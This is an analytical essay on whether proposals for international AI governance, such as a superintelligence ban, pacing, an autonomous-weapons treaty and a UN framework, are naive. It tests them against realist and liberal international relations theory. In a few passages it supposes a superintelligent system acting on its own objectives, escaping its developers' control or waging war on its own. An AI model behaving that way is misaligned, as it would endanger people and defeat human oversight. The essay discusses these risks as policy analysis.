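# Are proposals for AI governance and disarmament naive? The charges, the replies and the evidence

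## The proposals and the charge that they are naive

Proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments agree to limit how capable AI systems may become, how fast developers may improve them, or what armies may do with them. Some are proposals for arms control, which limits weapons or military activity by agreement but may leave arsenals in place. Others are closer to disarmament, the agreed reduction or abolition of a whole class of weapons. Critics often call such plans naive, usually because they think the planners underestimate how aggressive people are and how hard states compete. This is an old complaint in international politics. Idealism, which its critics call utopianism, is the view that law, reason and shared interest can overcome rivalry. Realism, the opposing family of theories, holds that states put their own security and power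 first because no higher authority protects them.

Many advocates answer that their plans don't depend on goodwill. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) calls for a safety pact "designed for a world without trust". Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering. She accepts that verification, the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement, cannot be perfect. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is in each party's interest. Her assumption that the parties won't trust each other is conservative, meaning that it is deliberately unfavourable to the proposal. Whether such assumptions are enough to defend a plan depends on the plan and on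 the critics' exact objections.

### The main types of proposal

The most drastic proposal is to ban or halt the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In the autumn of 2025 a group of scientists and political figures signed a statement asking for a prohibition until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called that statement "profoundly naive".

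A milder proposal is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. His plan ranges from outside evaluators working within AI companies to coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that proves possible.

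A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict machines that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Seven countries proposed negotiations on such rules before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the conference agreed only to two more years of talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The broadest proposal, and so far the vaguest, is a general UN framework for AI risks. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop one within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation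 to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The charge of naivety applies more strongly to some of these proposals than to others. Shared methods for testing models require fairly little of a government that distrusts its rivals, but a ban would require it to give up what may be the most powerful technology anyone has built, relying on its ability to monitor those rivals.

### An advocate's case for a ban

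*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) sets out the argument for asking that much. Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that works to keep humans in control of advanced AI. He argues that developers grow these systems from enormous amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and do not understand most of what goes on inside them. In his view, a superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is a tool that people use. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, and adds that finding one would not be enough, because without government action another company or country could still rush ahead with an unsafe system.

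He infers from this that no country would gain if anyone, itself included, built a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. The United States and China would each have their own reason to want a ban, even if they dislike each other.

The practical half of the argument concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from a very narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and the leading designs come overwhelmingly from the American firm NVIDIA. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large one in the United Arab Emirates. Under Miotti's treaty, each member would prevent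 the development of superintelligence at home. If an outsider tried to develop it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

Miotti acknowledges that there is "minimal appetite" in Washington for international cooperation, and that better algorithms and smaller chips could, perhaps within a few years, reduce the resources needed for superintelligence below what anyone can monitor. His reassurance from history is less convincing. He writes that people once said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record shows states not using the weapons they have, but North Korea and others acquired theirs during those years. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent acquisition, because on Miotti's own account the danger starts when somebody builds one.

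### Dodge and Hochberg's case against

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject nearly every step of such reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the article, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

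They argue that the United States and China want fundamentally different world orders, and that AI is a means to the power that would settle which one prevails. An agreement about the technology would not resolve that conflict. They expect China to take part only so far as its leaders see a comparative advantage in doing so. This is a concern with relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival rather than how much it gains in total.

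Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why Beijing keeps calling for international AI governance. The first is that Beijing "intends to cheat". American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that nobody in China did, so the treaty would bind only the United States in practice. The second is that China is behind, both in the leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down, and gain more if it sped up meanwhile.

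Arms control traditionally counts weapons and caps their number. Dodge and Hochberg next argue that inspections and ceilings would not work on the things states compete in when they develop AI, which are processor time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so a single model might help with a legal brief, a phishing campaign and the design of a protein in one day without leaving an inspector anything new to count. They state in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article and that they edited it. The objection is older than their article. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that sceptics thought a general-purpose civilian technology would be exceptionally hard to control.

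They also appeal to precedent. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the other parties knew but lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms control treaties. Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, sometimes ended up supplying people and know-how to weapons programmes.

They instead want the United States to use its control of the supply chain to deny chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to go as fast as possible itself. They cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

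Miotti's ban and Dodge and Hochberg's denial both depend on the same handful of companies, and both would weaken as that concentration fades. Dodge and Hochberg list leaks in present export controls, including a Singapore fraud case over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They treat these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty. The leaks hurt denial too, though probably less, since denial only has to keep a rival some distance behind, while a ban fails if even one party builds what it prohibits. Still, if authorities can trace chips well enough to make tighter export controls worthwhile, it is hard to argue that compute cannot be inspected at all.

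China's reaction to a proposed slowdown also counts against the account of its motives. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) notes that when Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A lagging power that wanted the leader to slow down had good reason to welcome the call. Perhaps Beijing only wants limits it designed itself, in which case Dodge and Hochberg could still be right about its aims. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes the reaction partly to fierce opposition to American containment. He thinks it may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

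### Seven claims inside one charge

Dodge and Hochberg base their case on rivalry between states and on which regimes obey the treaties they sign. It does not depend on humans being aggressive by nature, but other critics do mean that the proposals are naive about human nature. The word "naive" covers at least seven claims, and evidence that would settle one of them often doesn't help settle another.

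- People are aggressive. This is a matter for psychology and the study of human evolution.
- States are rivals. President Trump supplied an illustration in July 2026, when he told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", a remark that Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes with concern. Theories of international politics try to explain how deep such rivalry goes and whether it rules out agreements.
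- Rivals cheat. Here the compliance record of past treaties counts, including the treaties that states kept.
- Cheating cannot be seen. This is largely a technical question about chips, data centres and the ways of watching them. Timing matters as well, because of the danger of breakout: leaving or secretly breaking an agreement fast enough to gain a decisive lead before others can respond.
- Nobody will punish it. Versailles is much better evidence for this than for the claim about detection, since the other parties saw what Germany was doing.
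- Governments will not bind themselves or their companies. The agreement that Trump reached with technology executives in September 2026 relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press on at full speed.
- There is no route from here to an agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

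A good answer to one claim may not answer another. Proof that most people are peaceful would not make the United States and China less suspicious of each other, and detecting every violation would not make anyone willing to impose sanctions.

### Six conservative assumptions

One way to test a proposal is to grant the critics most of what they believe about governments and see what is left of it. A proposal answers a claim if it still works when:

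1. each government seeks its own security and power;
2. it cheats when it expects to gain by cheating;
3. it expects the same of others;
4. no world authority enforces anything (the condition that theorists call anarchy, which does not mean disorder);
5. domestic interests resist the costs;
6. leaders sometimes misjudge.

This list is harsher about cheating than Dodge and Hochberg, who expect the United States to comply. Wagman applies the suspicion to both sides, arguing that if Beijing held its developers back while believing that American labs were advancing in secret, it would have every reason to defect.

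Advocates most often leave out the possibility that leaders misjudge. Assuming misjudgement is more pessimistic than assuming rational selfishness, because a selfish government that calculates correctly will keep any agreement that serves its interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating brings a government 10 units of benefit whatever happens, punishment would do it 30 units of harm, and there is a one in two chance that the others catch and punish it. The expected harm is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than 10, so the government complies. If its leaders believe the chance is only one in four, they expect 7.5 units of harm and cheat, so the agreement breaks down even though the real incentives favoured compliance. Leaders can also err in the other direction, by mistaking a rival's harmless data centre for a violation and retaliating.

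*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports the view of those who favour racing, that attempts at cooperation "may be dangerously naive", and argues that the premises behind this view count against racing. Those premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. The paper also argues that haste would raise the risk of losing control of the system, and that even a system that stayed under control would give the people in charge of it enormous power at home.

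Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the others to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, good verification can be enough to prevent the race.

The argument is useful against someone who accepts its premises, which Katzke and Futerman say they assume without defending. But a half-informed government, convinced that superintelligence would win wars but not convinced that it could escape its makers' control, may well race, even if it is no more selfish than the states in their model.

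Some advocates make the dependence explicit. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title in one line: "Not if they understand the threat." The reply assumes very little about leaders' motives beyond fear for their own lives, but a great deal about their judgement.

### Whether an agreement would hold and whether states can reach one

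Calling a proposal naive also conflates the question of whether governments can reach an agreement with the question of whether it would hold once they had. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address these separately in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they write that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

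Dodge and Hochberg's arguments about cheating and inspection mostly address the first question. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, is concerned with the second. He says pacing would require the AI companies to agree on what counts as paced development and how to check it. The government would then have to want it, remove the legal barriers to coordination and write the result into law. Trump has shown no interest, and Congress seems unlikely to act in time. An agreement could face all these obstacles and still work well once in force.

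Planning for distrust mainly helps an agreement hold, but it can make one harder to reach. Intrusive inspections and heavy penalties reassure a government about its rivals, but the government has to accept them too. The Geneva talks, by contrast, produced an agreement that does not yet restrict any weapons. They took place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any one country could block a text, and the likely result, as ABC News put it, was a low common denominator.

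## What international relations theory says about rivals and agreements

Political writers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a peace plan that would work is useful if governments won't adopt it. Readers can use their theories to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and in particular whether a low opinion of states implies that agreements between them must fail. The theories can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do next year.

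### Saint-Pierre's plan and Rousseau's verdict

In 1713, during negotiations to end the War of the Spanish Succession, the French abbé Charles-Irénée Castel de Saint-Pierre published his *Project for Perpetual Peace in Europe*. Rulers had so far tried to keep the peace by signing treaties and by balancing the houses of France and Austria against each other. Saint-Pierre argued that neither method ensured that rulers would keep their promises. He wanted the eighteen main powers to sign a treaty of union, hold a permanent congress and submit their disputes to arbitration, roughly as the Dutch provinces, the Swiss cantons and the German principalities already did.

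Saint-Pierre worried about how his plan would look to practical people, despite his reputation as a utopian. An earlier draft covered every state in the world, but he limited it to Christian Europe after friends told him that the wider scope made the plan seem impossible. Dhondt, a legal historian, finds that Saint-Pierre wrote the 1717 edition to persuade the French Regent's diplomats, who were working on a similar settlement for Parma, Piacenza and Tuscany.

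Jean-Jacques Rousseau summarised the plan in 1756 and also wrote a separate judgement of it. Both texts appear in English in Rousseau's *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe* (1917). It is hard to tell whose ideas are whose in the summary, as Spector (2008) points out. In Rousseau's version the plan has five articles:

1. The rulers form an irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress that settles their disputes.
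2. Nineteen powers have one vote each and share the costs.
3. Everyone keeps the territory they hold on the day of signing and gives up older claims.
4. Any ruler who prepares for war, makes a hostile alliance or defies the congress becomes a public enemy. All the others must fight him until he submits and pays for the war.
5. The congress can make further rules by majority, but only a unanimous vote can change the articles.

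Rousseau then argues that the federation would remove each of the reasons princes fight. Conquest would be hopeless, because a conqueror would face everyone else at once. A prince safe from attack would have no reason to weaken his neighbour. Rousseau thinks many offensive wars are precautions. While nobody is secure, each ruler wants to strike at the moment that suits him, because otherwise his neighbour will. This is close to what political scientists now call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm.

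Rousseau writes that the plan takes men as they are, "unjust, grasping and setting their own interest above all things". He assumes only that they can see their interest and have the courage to act on it.

In the judgement, Rousseau decides that even this is too much. He distinguishes the real interest of princes, which is peace, from their apparent interest, which is to obey nobody. A prince who gambles on war thinks more about what he may win than about the risk, because he trusts his own cleverness. A federation that protected him from rebellion would also have to protect his subjects from him, and no prince would accept that. His ministers are worse, since they need wars to make themselves indispensable, reward their friends and get rid of rivals. So the same princes who would defend the federation if it existed will prevent anyone from founding it. Rousseau says Saint-Pierre understood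 how his institutions would work once they were running, but "judged like a child of the means for setting them in motion".

Of the six conservative assumptions, the plan handles selfishness and cheating well. It also starts from anarchy, although it aims to replace anarchy with a common army. It fails where domestic interests resist and where leaders misjudge, as Rousseau saw clearly.

He was probably too optimistic about what would happen after the federation was founded. He writes that if it existed for a single day it would last for ever, because experience would teach everyone its value. But rulers who are too vain to see their interest beforehand could easily lose sight of it again. His confidence also depends on no ruler, and no likely league of rulers, being able to beat all the rest. His translator C. E. Vaughan, writing during the First World War, pointed out that power in Europe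 had since passed to about half a dozen governments, and that Germany and Austria together could have fought the rest of the continent with a fair chance of winning. Collective punishment is even harder to arrange when the most likely offenders are the two strongest members, as they would be in an AI agreement that included the United States and China.

### Kant's devils need a state

Immanuel Kant seems to ask even less of people. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795; English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2010) he writes that a state is possible "even for a race of devils, as long as they can think". Each devil wants laws that protect him but secretly wants to be exempt from them. The constitution has to set their private aims against each other so that they behave in public as if they had none. Its designer needs to know how selfish creatures behave, but not how to improve them.

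Kant is describing a constitution inside one state, where a government can coerce its subjects, so his argument does not carry over directly to treaties between governments that distrust each other. He is far less confident about relations between states. He thinks reason requires them to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic. Because they refuse, he settles for a league against war that cannot compel its members and may break down at any time. He also has doubts about a single world power, because he expects it to become a soulless despotism and then collapse.

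Kant relies partly on domestic politics, rather than a world police, to prevent war. He argues that citizens will hesitate to vote for war because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage, while a ruler who treats the state as his property can declare war as casually as he would plan a party. He also expects trade to give states a selfish reason for peace. He admits that none of this allows anyone to predict peace, and claims only that it makes peace possible enough for people to have a duty to work towards it.

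An advocate can therefore use Kant's argument about devils only after explaining what would take the place of the state. Wagman's answer, which may be a good one but is not Kant's, is detection and consequences. The parties would have to supply both themselves.

### The modern charge at three levels

E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, gave the charge its modern form in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He attacked the interwar "utopians" for believing that the interests of states naturally harmonise, so that a government that disturbs the peace must be foolish or wicked. He thought this belief suited the satisfied powers, who could present their wish to keep what they had as the interest of mankind. A Chinese official could say much the same about a slowdown proposed by American companies that are in the lead. But Carr did not think realism was enough by itself, because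 a politics with no purpose beyond power gives people no reason to act. He wanted political thought to contain elements of both utopianism and realism.

In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr criticized the more ambitious idea of a world state, which some people wanted after Hiroshima. He argued that a government's authority rests on a community that already exists, and that supporters of a world state were wrong to think governments could create one by signing a constitution. He also did not think that fear of mutual destruction would be enough, because peoples had often united against a common enemy but not out of fear of each other.

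Rousseau's account of Henry IV of France fits this well. Saint-Pierre had cited Henry's plan for a Christian commonwealth as a precedent for his own. Rousseau replies that Henry spent years on secret diplomacy, offered each ally something it wanted, prepared an army of sixty thousand men, and was driven by the hope of humbling the Habsburgs. Even on Niebuhr's terms, the case for a ban on superintelligence is much stronger if governments see it as Miotti does, as an agent with objectives of its own, because it then starts to look like a common enemy. If they see it as a weapon in a rival's hands, it gives them one more reason to fear the rival.

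Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that politics follows laws rooted in human nature, which includes a drive for power. He held that people have weapons because they think they may need to fight, and that having weapons is not what makes them fight. Disarmament would therefore have to wait until rivals had settled their political quarrel.

John Mearsheimer explains why great powers compete without assuming that they have a drive for power. "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994) starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every great power can hurt the others, none can be certain what the others intend, all want to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. He concludes that great powers will fear one another and compete, and that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power without changing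 how states behave.

Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959) groups explanations of war by whether they find its main cause in human nature, in the domestic structure of states or in anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Waltz doubted that human nature could explain much alone, since it is present in peacetime too. Domestic structure matters, but he argued that even well-governed states have to worry about what others may do. He called anarchy a permissive cause, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them.

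Morgenthau's charge rests mainly on human nature and Mearsheimer's on anarchy. Rousseau's complaints about kings and ministers concern domestic structure, as does Dodge and Hochberg's argument that a treaty would bind only the United States. Niebuhr is harder to place because he argues that states lack a community, which is more than an authority.

What would count as a solution depends on the level at which a critic locates the problem. If the problem is anarchy, the United States has as much reason to cheat as China does, and inspectors have to go to both countries. If it is the Chinese regime, the main task is inspecting China, and a change in how Beijing makes decisions could ease the problem. If it is human nature, no treaty can remove the problem, but a treaty might still contain it, as Kant thought a constitution could restrain even a nation of devils.

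Mearsheimer's premises also overlap heavily with the conservative assumptions. He does not assume aggressive instincts or wicked regimes. Several theorists have tried to show that cooperation is possible on premises like his. If they are right, the general charge of naivety is much weaker.

### Gray's paradox

The British-American strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is self-defeating, a claim Dodge and Hochberg rely on. Gray's "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in serious limits on their weapons. Bauer, writing about conventional arms control since the Cold War, says more briefly that arms control is impossible when it is needed and unnecessary when it is possible. Gray's evidence is the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear negotiations that began in 1969.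 He argues that both followed the state of international relations and did nothing to change it.

Gray's former colleagues still use the argument. An August paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) opens its case with *House of Cards* and adds that, to protect the negotiating process, Washington tends to overlook violations and keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

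The paradox assumes that the need for limits rises and falls with hostility, and that any hostility great enough to create the need is also enough to prevent agreement. Neither assumption is obvious. Two governments that compete bitterly but do not want to fight may still need limits, because they fear an accidental war or resent paying for weapons that cancel each other out. Most great-power relations also fall somewhere between friendship and imminent war. An agreement that governments reach in a calm year might still be useful in a tense one, because its inspectors and telephone lines would already be in place.

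The paradox is also hard to test, because it can be made to fit almost any case. If two rivals sign a treaty, a follower of Gray could say that they did not really need it. To test the paradox, someone would have to measure how much the rivals needed a treaty before knowing whether the negotiations succeeded.

Bauer replies that arms control remains useful partly because it has expanded into measures such as exchanging information and building confidence. This partly concedes Gray's argument, since a suspicious government can accept these measures more easily than a cut in its forces. But it also suggests that governments have options besides serious limits or no agreement at all.

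With AI, the paradox applies most strongly where governments want the technology in order to defeat each other, as Dodge and Hochberg describe. Miotti worries instead that a developer might lose control of a system that nobody intended to use in a war. That danger would exist even between friendly countries, so the need for an agreement would not rise with hostility, as Gray's argument requires it to. Hostility would still make the agreement harder to get.

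Gray had complained earlier, in *The Urge to Compete* (1974), that the modern arms control community, formed between 1958 and 1960, had still not rigorously studied arms competition itself. This complaint is fairer, because anyone who wants to stop an arms race needs a theory of why the rivals are competing.

### Arms control between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Its purposes were to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. The United States and the Soviet Union could remain rivals and still cooperate, as long as there was some outcome that both wanted to avoid.

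Schelling and Halperin's central example is surprise attack. If whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's bombers and missiles, each side has a reason to strike first even if it doesn't want a war, because the other has the same reason. Each side can weaken that reason by protecting its own forces well enough to survive an attack. Sometimes that means having more weapons of a particular kind, which is why Schelling and Halperin did not equate arms control with disarmament. They also thought that rivals could restrain themselves in step with each other without signing anything.

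In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, agreed with people like Morgenthau that arms races grow out of political conflicts. But he did not accept that rivals had to resolve their conflict before reaching an agreement. He thought they needed some minimum of political will, and that an agreement could then make the remaining conflict less dangerous. Bull was sceptical about general disarmament, partly because a disarmed state still knows how to make weapons and can rearm.

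This tradition has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a paper from the University of Maryland's centre for international security studies, describes how analysts of strategic stability came to see arms control as a set of narrow, technical constraints. It warns American supporters of arms control not to assume that other states would reject every measure that could win support at home. Proposals to stop superintelligence altogether are much broader. They can rest on the same premise that enemies share an interest in avoiding disaster, but they need far more intrusive cooperation than protecting each other's missiles did.

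**When the security dilemma eases.** In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why some rivals frighten each other much more than others under the same anarchy. He pointed to whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. These two factors combine to give four situations.

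| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case: arming for safety threatens others, and waiting is risky | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show their intentions and others get a warning | The safest case |

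Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" classifies the situations states face by whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether offensive preparations can be told apart from defensive ones. Rousseau's nervous princes are in the most dangerous of the four situations, where attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike. Jervis shows that anarchy, the absence of a government above states, does not put every state in that situation, which is a problem for the argument that anarchy alone leads to constant conflict.

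His scheme is less comforting about AI. AI belongs in the top row because it is a general-purpose technology, but its column is less clear. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview, one of Dodge and Hochberg's examples, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An attacker can exploit such flaws and a defender can repair them. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the model, but Dodge and Hochberg think this only delayed the offensive use. If they are right, AI belongs in the worst corner, and a government that builds up its AI to protect itself will look like one preparing to attack.

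But an agreement may change which row applies. Inspectors may be unable to tell a peaceful model from a military one but still able to tell a very large training run from a small one. If an agreement banned the large runs, observers would have a difference to look for. Verification would then help ease the security dilemma as well as catch cheats.

**Cooperation among selfish states.** In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that states are rational, self-interested and subject to no higher authority, and asked when they would still cooperate. He distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state's selfish policy already suits the others and they have nothing to negotiate. Cooperation is needed when their policies conflict and governments have to adjust them to one another.

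Keohane argued that selfish governments often miss bargains that would benefit them all, because bargains are hard to negotiate and no government can be sure the others will keep them. Institutions can help even if they can't coerce anyone. They set rules that make violations recognisable, collect information on who is complying, and bring the same governments together on many issues, so that a reputation for cheating on one issue hurts a government on the others. Governments support such institutions because they are useful, and how useful they are depends partly on the number of future dealings.

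Keohane gives a better reason than Rousseau did to think that agreements are easier to keep than to make. Institutions are hard to set up, so governments have a selfish reason to maintain the ones they have, even after the country that sponsored them has lost power. Few such institutions exist for AI. Most of Keohane's cases also concern trade, money and oil, where a government that is cheated loses some income and can retaliate later, but a government may be unable to retaliate after a rival's successful breakout. His argument therefore applies better to regular testing and incident reporting than to a ban that one violation could defeat.

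Charles Glaser, also an American political scientist, addressed security directly in "Realists as Optimists" (1994). The paper keeps structural realism's usual premises, including anarchy and uncertainty about motives, and argues that self-help will sometimes lead states to cooperate. It faults other realists for counting the risk of trusting a rival but overlooking the risks of competing with it. A state can lose an arms race, or win one and be less safe because the build-up convinces the rival that it faces an aggressor.

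A government that wants only security should therefore compare the two dangers. Cooperation looks better where the government can detect cheating in time to respond, where defence is fairly easy, and where an agreement lets it show that it isn't greedy. An action shows this convincingly only if a greedy state would be reluctant to take it. Giving up the forces needed for conquest is more convincing than a speech about peace, because a state planning conquest could easily make the speech but would want to keep the forces.

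Glaser comes closest to directly answering the charge of naivety, because his assumptions about states are no more optimistic than Mearsheimer's. He argues that whether rivals should cooperate depends on the technology and the available means of inspection, rather than on a general prediction about how states behave. He does not claim that cooperation is always wise, and for some kinds of AI agreement the conditions may well be unfavorable.

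### The objection from relative gains

Joseph Grieco thought Keohane had underestimated the obstacles to cooperation. In "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), he argued that a government fears being cheated, but also worries that a partner who keeps the agreement will gain more from it and use that advantage later. His formula is U = V − k(W − V), where U is what the agreement is worth to the state, V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose the state gains 4 and its partner gains 6. If k = 1, the agreement is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the state signs. If it regards the partner as a likely enemy and k = 3, the agreement is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and it refuses, even though it would have been richer and nobody would have cheated. Mearsheimer uses the same argument to explain why institutions do so little about security.

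Rousseau had noticed the problem two centuries earlier. He wrote of the commercial benefits of peace that "being common to all States, they will be appreciated by none", because a prince who wants more power than his rivals looks for gains they don't share.

Critics told Castel de Saint-Pierre that his proposed union would help French and Spanish trade at the expense of the English and the Dutch. He replied that trade would grow in proportion, so a country with a third of it would still have a third. That should satisfy a government that cares about its share, but it won't satisfy one that cares about the size of the gap. If two countries' trade doubles from 30 and 10 to 60 and 20, the ratio stays the same but the gap grows from 20 to 40.

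Duncan Snidal argued in "Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation" (1991) that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a bargain with one partner may fall behind all the others who accept theirs. If there are only two states and they care only about their relative position, they have no bargain to make, since one side's gain is the other's loss. This makes agreement on AI harder, because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else that each mostly watches the other. Third countries with chips, talent or models of their own reduce the problem, but probably not by much.

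Robert Powell's "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory" (1991) argues that how much states worry about a rival gaining more than they do depends on what the rival could do with the advantage. Governments can ignore a modest lead if war would be ruinous even for the stronger side, because the lead is hard to turn into a threat, but not if it would let the rival win a war with few losses. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage are therefore describing the conditions in which relative gains matter most. The exception is a government that expects everyone, itself included, to lose control of the system, because it would have no lead to protect.

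Glaser adds that security differs from money in that a nervous rival who feels safer under an agreement may become less likely to attack, which benefits both sides. Grieco himself accepted that governments can balance an agreement through concessions and side payments.

How unevenly a limit affects rivals depends on its form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading country's best AI systems have a capability of 10 and the follower's have 8. A ceiling of 12 would eventually let both reach 12, erasing the lead, while a freeze at present levels would preserve it. The leader will therefore dislike the ceiling and the follower will dislike the freeze, even if both are certain that nobody will cheat. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a general slowdown favours China is sound in this respect. Inspections would not solve this problem. Negotiators would have to offer the losing side something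 else it values, and no theory guarantees that they can find it.

### A proposal that needs better states

Most of these replies depend on information, penalties or compensation. The Universal Global Peace Treaty, which John Draper has developed with Elias Carayannis and others, depends much more on what states think of themselves and each other. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) presents it as a way to reduce the risk that a government will use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the system will make war on its own. The treaty would formally end declarations of war. It would also aim to end existing hot and cold wars and civil wars, and to stop anyone from attacking a country for developing superintelligence.

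The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. Members would take complaints about breaches to the United Nations, and an optional protocol would commit them to ending civil wars by negotiation. A companion convention would prohibit cyberweapons and superintelligent weapons in language modelled on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

Draper traces the idea to Kant and credits him with a plan for peace through "a democratic state of states". This overstates what Kant proposed. Kant expected governments to reject a world republic, so he settled for a league, and he considered democracy, in his own narrow sense of the word, a form of despotism.

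The main theoretical support for an AI treaty is "conforming instrumentalism", a term from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla. He studied British and American archives to find out why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. He found that they calculated their own interests, but also strongly wished to look like civilised states and avoid the disapproval of others. Supporters of the AI treaty expect similar pressures to work on governments developing AI. They accept that purely self-interested states might all sign the treaty and then break it.

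The proposal therefore assumes that:

- governments care enough about their standing to give up a chance of dominating the world;
- states outside the treaty will feel pressure to follow it, including those building the most dangerous systems;
- the United Nations will act on breaches by its strongest members;
- education for peace will gradually change what governments want.

Its supporters hope that a superintelligence might similarly take the treaty as evidence of what humanity values and hesitate to go to war.

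Of the six conservative assumptions, the treaty clearly fails the ones about cheating, suspicion and the lack of a world authority. A government that cheats to gain an advantage has little to fear except disapproval, and the potential advantage in this case is very large. A government that expects others to cheat has no inspections to reassure it. By contrast, the AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website states in its preamble that its stability relies on the ability to verify everyone's compliance. The UN Security Council can order enforcement, but the United States and China can each veto the order.

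The low threshold for ratification increases the suspicion. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026), an article on cooperation in AI governance, argues that only global agreements help to prevent arms races in AI weapons, because if even one country starts developing them, others have an incentive to follow. That may be too strong, since an agreement among the few countries capable of building a given weapon could help a good deal, but forty ratifications from countries with no advanced AI would do very little.

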